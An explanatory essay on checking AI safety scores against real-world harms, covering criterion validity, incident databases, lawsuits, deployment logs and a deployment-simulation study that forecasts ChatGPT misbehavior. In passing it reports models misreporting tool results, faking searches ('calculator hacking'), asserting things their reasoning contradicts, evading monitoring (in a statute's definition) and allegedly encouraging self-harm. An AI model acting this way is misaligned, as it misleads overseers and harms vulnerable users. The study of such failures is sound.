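# Validating AI safety scores against realized harms when catastrophes have never occurred

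## What it means to check a safety score against an outcome

A safety score is a number or grade, from a test or assessment, that people read as a measure of how safe an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Such scores shape decisions before release, procurement rules and the documents that developers publish about their models, yet *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that people rarely audit what the scores measure. One way to audit a score is to compare it with what later happens. That is possible in principle for harms that AI already causes in ordinary use, but not yet for catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks, because no AI system is known to have caused one.

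OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model, reports scores of both kinds. One group of tests checks whether the model notices signs of self-harm risk and replies safely in conversations where typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Another measures how often the model refuses to give unsafe help in response to adversarial prompts, some of them about biological risks. Suppose a model scores 97 percent on each (an invented figure). What would someone need to learn, a year later, to know whether either score was accurate?

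The self-harm result is a present-harm score, meaning it concerns harm that already occurs in ordinary use. An investigator could look for injuries among each model's users, identify those that came after an unsafe reply, and check whether models with better scores had fewer of them. A score for help with a mass-casualty weapon is a catastrophic-risk score. The most direct evidence for checking it would be an attack that killed a great many people and in which the model's help made a difference.

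Even for self-harm, comparing a safety score with realized harm takes several steps. OpenAI built its main set of test conversations around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and cautions that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the released model replies unsafely. An unsafe reply is also one that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone is actually harmed. And people may disagree about which replies were unsafe, because Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes users' intentions in these conversations as often ambiguous, with no clear-cut right response.

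### Criteria and constructs

Psychologists have been checking tests, mainly aptitude tests, against outcomes for most of a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A criterion is the outcome used to check a score, and it is measured separately from the score. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a paper from SIOP, the professional society for the psychology of work, lists absenteeism, staff turnover and job performance as common criteria in that field. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a criterion, which can be measured directly, with a construct, which is abstract and needs proxies. Accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Safety is also a construct, but the number of users whom hospitals treated for self-harm within a week of a chatbot conversation is a criterion.

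Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts the outcome it is checked against, called the criterion. It is predictive when the outcome comes later, as when a university compares applicants' test scores with their grades a year on. The AI equivalent would be comparing a model's self-harm safety score from before release with the rate of injuries among its users over the following year.

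Validation is concurrent when the score and the criterion are measured at the same time. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how language models behave as mental-health counselors, is a small example. An automated grader rated the severity of harm in 100 dialogues, and two experts independently judged each dialogue harmful or not. The grader and experts agreed on 78 to 87 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39, because graders who both give most dialogues the same label will often agree by accident. The criterion here is expert opinion about a transcript, and nobody in the study observed an injury.

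Salaudeen and colleagues allow the criterion to be any validated standard, including another test, rather than requiring it to be a real-world harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks, with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). Across 19 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues interpret the result as agreement between two measures of one behavior, not as evidence of safety in general. They also describe their outside measures as stand-ins for real-world harm.

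Content validity is the extent to which the test items cover everything the score is supposed to measure. A self-harm test made up only of blunt single questions would have poor content validity, because people also raise the subject indirectly, through fiction, or over many messages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and found that 68 percent relied on single exchanges.

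Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the property it names. HELM Safety, for instance, averages five benchmarks into one number that people commonly read as "safety". *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* analyzed the underlying responses and found that several separate dimensions predicted unseen responses far better than one did, which counts against reading the average as a measure of one thing. Weak construct validity is common. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that roughly half tested abstract notions such as "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition.

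Some faults of this sort are visible without outcome data. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's headline metric, ahead of five of the 21 models they tested. AgentHarm deducts credit for each part of a harmful task that an agent completes but does not score refusal separately, so an agent that tries and fails through incompetence can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm but last of the same 18 at recognizing harmless records as harmless on R-Judge.

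Testing a safety score's criterion validity requires an observed outcome, but researchers can study its content and construct validity without one. How much those studies can establish on their own depends partly on what validity is, which psychometricians dispute.

### Two ways for a criterion to be bad

Having an outcome to check against is not enough either, because the outcome measure may be poor. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) starts from the premise that what a validity study implies depends first on whether the criterion (the outcome measure) is valid and accepted, and only second on how strong the correlation is.

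The council's example was the aptitude test that the US armed forces give to recruits. For years the services had validated it against training grades, which were available and reasonably reliable, but what they cared about was performance on the job. Training grades came largely from written tests and could leave out how well recruits handled equipment. The council calls this criterion deficiency, meaning that the measure omits or underrepresents an important part of what it should capture. Written tests also reward verbal ability more than the job does, which is an example of criterion contamination, where something other than the intended outcome affects the measure.

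Criteria for AI safety scores can have both faults. Complaints to the developer, for example, are a deficient criterion for a self-harm score where the harm is most severe, because people who have died cannot complain and their families may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Complaints are also a contaminated criterion, because a week of news coverage can double them while the number of injuries stays the same. Incident databases have gaps too, as do deployment logs, which record what a released system and its users wrote and did.

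The council adds that contamination is most damaging when the irrelevant factor also influences the score. Suppose a developer uses one language model to grade both its pre-release test and its deployment logs, and this grader gives higher marks to replies that mention a helpline. Models that mention helplines will then do well on both, and the correlation will be high even if no users were better off.

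In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal, which every usable criterion only approximates. For a self-harm score, the ultimate criterion would be something like the number of people who came to harm but would not have without the model, and no log contains that number.

### An invented example with ten models

The table below illustrates a criterion check with invented figures. Ten models take a self-harm test before release, and over the following year investigators count serious injuries per million conversations about self-harm. Rank 1 is the safest on both measures.

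| Model | Safe replies on the test (%) | Score rank | Injuries per million conversations | Harm rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 96 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 93 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 91 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 88 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 85 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| H | 82 | 8 | 21 | 10 | 4 |
| I | 78 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
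| J | 70 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). With no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here S is 34 and n is 10, so the correlation is 1 − 204/990, or about 0.79. Models that did better on the test tended to have lower harm rates afterwards. Real data like this would be good evidence of predictive validity.

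But the correlation would still be 0.79 if every injury rate were a hundred times higher, because the ranks would not change, so it cannot show whether model A is safe enough to release. It also does not show that a proportional change in the score means the same proportional change in injuries. Yu and colleagues criticize toxicity scores on the same grounds, since halving the score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. Nor does the correlation show what caused the injuries. Model H might power a companionship app whose users are lonelier and more distressed than most, in which case its 21 injuries per million may be due more to the users than to the replies.

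The choice of a rate over a total matters too. Yu and colleagues estimated potential harm to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. Two models had the same rate of substandard replies, 12.5 percent, and yet the estimated burden of one was about 14 times that of the other, largely because they assumed it had 59 percent of the users and its rival 3 percent. (They say plainly that these figures illustrate exposure and do not measure realized clinical harm.)

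Selection can also lower the correlation. If developers release only models that score above 90, the investigators will see only models A to E, and the correlation among those five falls to 0.30. It falls because these models are too alike for the test to separate, not because the test has got worse.

With only ten models, a standard approximation puts the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.79 at roughly 0.3 to 0.95. That approximation treats the models as independent draws, which several models from one developer are not. In real data on seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge measures, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

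A respectable correlation also leaves many individual errors. The National Research Council gives a hypothetical example of 400 people whose test scores correlate at 0.40 with their job performance, which it considers not unusual in practice. Of the 100 people with low scores, 47 are unacceptable at the job, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. An employer can tolerate two bad hires in a hundred, but a model with a high safety score and a high harm rate may have millions of users before anyone notices.

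### What counts as a catastrophe

To check the other 97 percent, the one about weapons, the injuries column would have to hold catastrophes, so the word needs a fixed meaning. I take it from California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage above one billion dollars, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack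 or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A catastrophe is an event in which such a risk comes true.

Small changes in wording change which harms count as catastrophic. The opening summary of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), refers to "more than 50 deaths" and omits the serious injuries that the statute also counts. The phrase "single incident" matters even more. If sixty people took their own lives over a year after sixty separate conversations with one chatbot, the number of deaths would exceed fifty, but on a plain reading no single incident would have caused them. Catastrophe in this sense is therefore a sudden event with particular causes, not just a larger amount of present harm.

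If the table uses that criterion, all ten models get a zero. The correlation is then undefined, rather than zero, because the general formula, which allows for ties, divides by the spread of the outcomes, and that spread is zero when every outcome is the same.

A lower threshold would provide outcomes to record. The statute has a lower tier, the "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes some cases with no injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report these incidents to the state, and there may eventually be enough of them to compare with scores.

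Checking the score against less severe outcomes would test something different, though. For example, a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might be checked against police reports of people who asked a chatbot about pathogens and went on to attempt something. Most of those people would probably be amateurs whom the police found easy to catch. A model could refuse to help any of them, and its score could correlate well with the reports, yet it could still give a trained microbiologist the one piece of advice they lacked. As a criterion for mass-casualty risk, the police reports are deficient in the council's sense because they leave out the rare and capable attacker, who is the reason for having the test. Injuries from a loss of control would be no better, since they have entirely different causes. Each step down in severity provides more data but requires a further assumption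 that the small events and the large ones have the same causes.

Outcomes can therefore show that a present-harm score is wrong, but they cannot yet do this for a catastrophic-risk score. The criterion for present harm may be deficient, contaminated and expensive to collect, but it varies from model to model, so a bad test can fail against it. The criterion for catastrophic risk has so far taken the same value for every model. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The revision may well have been sensible, but there are no outcomes yet that could show which grade was more accurate.

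## Incidents, complaints and deployment logs as records of harm

An investigator could replace the invented injuries in the ten-model example with real ones from incident databases, complaints (including lawsuits) and deployment logs. People keep these records for reasons other than checking safety scores, and each kind covers different steps between a model and an injured person.

That path starts when a researcher writes a test item and the model produces an output. After release, a user receives a similar output (exposure). The user then acts on it, and the user or someone else is hurt. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls the events between deployment and injury the "chain of harm", and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behavior is directly linked to the injury. The table shows what each record covers.

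| Record | Test item | Output | Exposure | User action | Injury | Number of uses known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Test prompts only |
| Deployment log | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the user writes about it | Rarely | Yes |
| Complaint or lawsuit | No | If someone kept the conversation | For the people in the case | As alleged | As alleged or documented | No |
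| Incident database | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | As reported | As reported | No |

Checking a safety score against actual injuries requires joining at least two records, because the score is based on the test item and the model's output, while an injury occurs at the end of the chain of events that follows an output.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that has collected news reports of AI harms and near misses since November 2020. The public submits reports, and editors review them and number each incident. The numbers in its *Large language model developers* index reach at least 1836. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find and classify news stories, showed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026. A slightly later copy of the page showed about 17,048, so the total can fall.

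The OECD total is more than nine times as large partly because the monitor also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. Of 17 consecutive entries dated September 12 to 14, 2026, eight were hazards. One of the eight was a public warning by China's minister of state security, and two others covered the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development.

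Neither total is a count of victims. Hoffmann explains that one incident number in the AI Incident Database may cover a single harm or several that journalists combined into one story. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

Both databases also lack a count of how often AI systems are used, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per use. The OECD reports incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, so it is a poor measure of the risk of using AI.

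Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's count had already passed the 2024 total. A rise like this can have three sources, because the count is a product:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Suppose use of an AI system triples, harms per use fall by half, and the share of harms that is recorded rises from 3 to 4 percent (invented figures). The number of recorded harms doubles, even though each use is half as dangerous.

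The share of incidents that gets recorded depends on what the editors have time for. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's next roundup lists 108, and the one for May to July 2026 lists 148, so the number of new entries rose by nearly half in nine months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters in the latest batch as frequencies, since some came from working through older reports. Election deepfakes in Kosovo prompted him to search older local press coverage, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Another concerns earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023. Counts for past years therefore keep changing too, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions.

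Safety scores are given to particular models, but Hoffmann notes that outside observers generally can't tell which model was inside a system that did harm. This is a bigger problem for validation than for counting, because an injury that can't be traced to a model can't be compared with any model's score.

### Who gets hurt, and how

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures on generative AI. The team took 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Two team members coded each incident by hand for harms, victims and causes, allowing more than one cause per incident.

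Problems in how people used the system appeared in 301 incidents, and 198 involved malicious use, largely through deepfakes. Failures of development and evaluation appeared in 118, including 56 in which a model stated falsehoods as fact. Design problems, mainly in how training data was collected, appeared in 112. Most incidents harmed people or groups who were not using the system, such as the subjects of fake pornography or companies that paid an impostor.

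An earlier analysis of 639 reports on AI of all kinds, which Li and colleagues cite, found instead that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. It covered a different mix of systems and used language models for the classification, and either difference could explain the disagreement. On intent, an undated version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tags 51 percent of incidents as intentional, and 329 of the 426 in its misuse category as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. This fits the finding about malicious use but does not confirm it independently, because both teams drew on the AI Incident Database.

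Li and colleagues coded a failure of safety guardrails in 13 of the 499 incidents and weak resistance to adversarial prompts in 19, so at most 32 incidents with these codes could test a refusal score. The true number may be higher, because a model that helps a fraudster without any resistance also has a refusal problem, and the coders may have recorded such cases only as malicious use. Refusal scores don't cover some other incidents. For example, every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind fake nude images was built on an open-source model.

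Physical harm was rare, occurring in nine incidents, including five deaths and one case of self-harm. Some harms in the dataset may never have happened, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report left the outcome unclear. In one report, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The coders did not know whether the dog could have recovered, but they coded the decision as a mistake that caused the owner significant harm.

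Incident databases also miss harm that builds up slowly. Hoffmann gives the example of AI companions' effect on human relationships, which rarely happens on a particular day. This gap is serious for a self-harm score, because a user's condition may worsen over months of conversation without producing anything a journalist would report.

### Complaints and lawsuits

Complaints come from users, relatives and third parties, and go to developers, regulators or courts. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that not all developers have a channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what harm occurred. A count of complaints is of little use for validating safety scores if a rude answer and a suicide attempt are both recorded as "unsafe content".

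Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only four jurisdictions had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The mandates cover different events. Chinese providers must give users a way to report problems and must themselves report "illegal content" to the government, which is an output rather than an injury. The EU's AI Act will require reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators once that provision takes effect. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers a duty to report and also creates a hotline for the public.

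Lawsuits are fewer and much more detailed. A mother sued OpenAI after her 24-year-old daughter died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT criticized crisis hotlines, validated thoughts of self-harm and never triggered a human review. The AI Incident Database records the case as an allegation. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT-4o discouraged him from going to hospital before doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism. He names the model in his claim, so an investigator could match the claim to that model's safety score, which is rarely possible with a news report.

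Court cases are an unrepresentative sample of harms. Someone has to find the conversation, believe it contributed to the harm, and persuade a lawyer that the defendant is worth suing. Cases involving severe injuries and large companies are therefore more likely to be filed. An open-weight model that people run on their own computers could cause as much harm per conversation as a large company's model and never appear in a court file.

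Proving causation is harder still, because people who raise suicide with a chatbot are often already at risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people raise it in a year, 2 percent of them receive an unsafe reply, and 0.5 percent would attempt suicide even if every reply were safe. If an unsafe reply raises that risk by a tenth, 110 of the 20,000 people who received one would attempt suicide, compared with 100 if their replies had been safe.

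Suppose 110 attempts followed unsafe replies, and 100 of them would have happened anyway. The replies are then responsible for ten extra attempts, so on these figures alone the chance that the reply made the difference in any one case is 10 in 110, or 9 percent. That chance would exceed one half only if an unsafe reply more than doubled the risk. Details can strengthen an individual case, for instance if the person followed a suggestion in the reply exactly. But courts also consider matters such as the developer's duties and warnings, so a verdict doesn't measure whether the model caused the injury, and a settlement may not produce a finding.

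Wei and Heim describe a more complete reporting system for pesticides in the United States, which receives reports from farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and other sources. Many of these sources see the injury first and then look for a product that might have caused it. The equivalent for chatbots would be an emergency department that asked every patient with a self-inflicted injury about recent conversations with a chatbot. It would find cases that nobody had thought to complain about, and it would also identify patients who had not used a chatbot, who are needed as a comparison group.

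### Deployment logs

Of the three records, only deployment logs provide a denominator for calculating rates. The developer's systems create them automatically, so the developer can state how many conversations touched on self-harm and in what share of those the model replied badly. OpenAI has used production data to check rates that it predicted before release.

A deployment log records text, but the injury happens outside the conversation. Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, a user whom OpenAI later identified as the suspect had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database, an automated system reportedly flagged the chats, reviewers looked at them, and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it saw no credible, imminent threat. OpenAI could connect the chats with the attack only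 after learning about the attack from outside. Similarly, if a user in distress stops writing, the log doesn't show whether they recovered, moved to another chatbot or died.

Relevant conversations are also hard to find because they are rare. If 500 of a million messages concern self-harm, a classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest (invented accuracy figures) will flag 475 messages correctly and 9,995 incorrectly. The share of messages flagged would be about 21 times the share that concern self-harm. A developer's figure for how many users are in mental distress therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the classifier's error rates and corrects for them.

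Researchers outside a company have to estimate such figures from other sources. Yu and colleagues started from a survey-based estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers had used generative AI for mental-health advice, and an assumption about how often they did so. They estimated that in roughly 100,000 ChatGPT interactions a month, a teenager who wrote about self-injury received an inadequate reply, meaning one with too little empathy or understanding. OpenAI could check the number of conversations directly.

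### Multiplying failure by prevalence

The same authors propose a simpler way to move a benchmark score one step along the chain. Of the benchmarks in their review, 79 percent report safety mainly or only as a pass rate, which gives a failure on a common request the same weight as a failure on a very rare one. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of unsafe responses by how common such requests are:

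calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper's worked example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about current systems. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries. The last column below applies the formula to the numbers in the paper's main table.

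| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate as printed | Result as printed | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

In the main table, the rows for self-harm and hate are correct apart from rounding, but the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content are swapped. The appendix to the same work lists refusal rates of 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, for which the formula gives 0.0012 and 0.0115. With the error corrected, the model would answer a request for sexual content about once in 87 queries, one about violence once in 830, and one about self-harm once in 91,000.

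Within a single category, the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so the models keep their order, but the order can change when categories are combined. In the appendix data, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85 percent of requests over the four categories and Llama 3 8B refused 83 percent. Adding up the calibrated frequencies instead gives about 20 answered requests per thousand queries for Claude 3 Opus and 14 for Llama 3 8B, because sexual requests are by far the most common and Claude 3 Opus refused fewer of them. Weighting by frequency alone also treats an explicit story as being as harmful as encouragement to self-harm, and Yu and colleagues accept that the formula needs a separate term for severity.

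The formula makes two other assumptions that are doubtful for self-harm. It treats every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, although a flat refusal may be the worst reply to someone in distress. It also assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on test prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat has its own sampling biases, and they claim only that even rough prevalence estimates can change how a score is interpreted.

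Even a perfectly calibrated frequency would measure only exposure. Yu and colleagues go further and estimate a medium-sized platform's annual liability for copyright infringement. They use GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6 percent failure rate on jailbreak prompts that asked for copyrighted material. They assume that 1 percent of queries are of this kind, which is the share of all jailbreaks in WildChat, because they had no figure for copyright alone. They divide 3,944 federal lawsuits by about two million takedown notices to get a 0.2 percent chance that an infringement leads to legal action. Multiplying these three rates by 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591 gives an annual liability of about $14,000.

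That estimate is probably too low even on its own assumptions, because $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, and a few very large awards pull the ordinary average far above it. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average and the expected liability are both about 13 times higher.

The calculation can produce an amount of money because public records include counts of the notices, lawsuits and awards in its later steps. For self-harm, the corresponding figure would be the share of unsafe replies that lead to an injury that would not otherwise have happened. Logs can't provide that figure because they end with the conversation. Lawsuits leave out everyone who received the same reply and was not harmed, so they can't provide it either.

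## How well pre-release scores predict behavior after release

Deployment logs rarely record injuries, but they do record a released model's replies to users. A developer can therefore test the predictive validity of its pre-release scores against unsafe replies instead of injuries. The fullest such test so far appears to be OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT and then counted how often it did.

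### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, takes its test items from real conversations, so nobody has to write them. For the release of GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, it had five steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of user messages from GPT-5.2 conversations. They kept everything that came before each message and deleted everything after it.
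2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
4. A grading model labeled each reply using fixed instructions, and the share of replies with a given fault became the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the same grading model labeled replies from GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers compared the two rates.

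The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and more than half were with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 faults: eleven kinds of harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and nine kinds of misconduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, graded the conversations. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

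A forecast is worth making only if it beats easier methods, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two. The first is Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI publishes the scores in its system cards, and they cover nine of the 20 faults. The second method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

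### Which way the rates moved

The simplest prediction is whether a fault will become more or less common. Nine faults and three launches give 27 comparisons between the simulation and Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues emphasize the 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92 percent of those, compared with 54 percent for Challenging Prompts. The table also covers the other 14.

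| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

When rates changed only a little, neither method did much better than a coin toss. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, argues that large changes are the most important ones to get right. That is reasonable, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, and so can't tell which predictions the 92 percent figure applies to.

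Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts came from its extremism prompts. All four models got perfect scores on them, so the test predicted no change at any launch, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. The real rate of extremist content rose at two launches and fell at one. Excluding extremism, the simulation correctly predicted 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Harder extremism prompts might have closed much of the gap between the two methods.

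### Whether the forecasts beat doing nothing

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of fault and launch, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 100 to 1,000. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

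These figures are less impressive than they look, because some faults are consistently far more common than others. In real conversations, GPT-5.4 presented something as true when its private reasoning indicated otherwise about 322 times per 100,000 replies, and gave unsafe help with self-harm about 4 times per 100,000. Any forecast in which common faults stay common will therefore correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues publish, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

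The formal comparison came out much the same. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate q, and K faulty replies among N, the score is

−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation beat the old rate on 11 of the 20 faults but not on average (p = 0.66, where a value near zero would be evidence in its favor). A few common faults dominate that average. The simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, much further from the real 322 than GPT-5.2's rate of 268. It did far better on misreported tool results, forecasting 198 when the old rate was 65 and the real one turned out to be 207.

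Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to how similarly GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 behaved. For eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. But this comparison favors the simulation, because choosing faults whose rates changed this much guarantees that the old rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5 on all 11.

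The team registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

| Version of the comparison | p against the old rate | p against Challenging Prompts |
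|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts predate the release, and they did not clearly beat either rival method. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts has a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their openness about this is a good reason to trust the other figures, but the simulation still has no confirmed advantage over assuming that nothing will change.

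### The self-harm score in four models

The study's self-harm figures are the nearest thing in print to the invented ten-model example, with unsafe replies in the column for injuries.

| Model | Unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts (%) | Simulation's forecast per 100,000 replies | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | No forecast | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
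| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts fell by a factor of four, while the failure rate in actual use fell by a third. Taking the test result to mean that GPT-5.4 was four times safer would have been badly wrong. Test rates also can't be converted to real rates with a fixed multiplier, because models failed between about 350 and 1,300 times as often on the test as in use, depending on the model.

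The simulation's forecast is in the right units, but for GPT-5.2 it was almost four times too low. Luck may account for part of that because these faults are so rare. In a sample of 200,000 replies, the forecast rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three faulty replies, and the real rate of 5.0 amounts to ten. The real rates of the first three models are so close that sampling error could account for the differences, which leaves very little for a test to predict.

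### What caused the largest errors

The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three.

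An error like this could arise because users changed what they asked, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the requests were real, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulated conditions had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

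The team suspects that the main cause of the errors was its use of different software from the version that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be more accurate. Errors caused by changes in how people use the models may be harder to remove. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions during those weeks complicate the comparison.

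Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was also the only new kind of misbehavior the team knew of in these launches. The automated audit would have caught it before release, but the researchers ran the audit afterwards. They describe catching one fairly common behavior as limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

### Models that recognize a test

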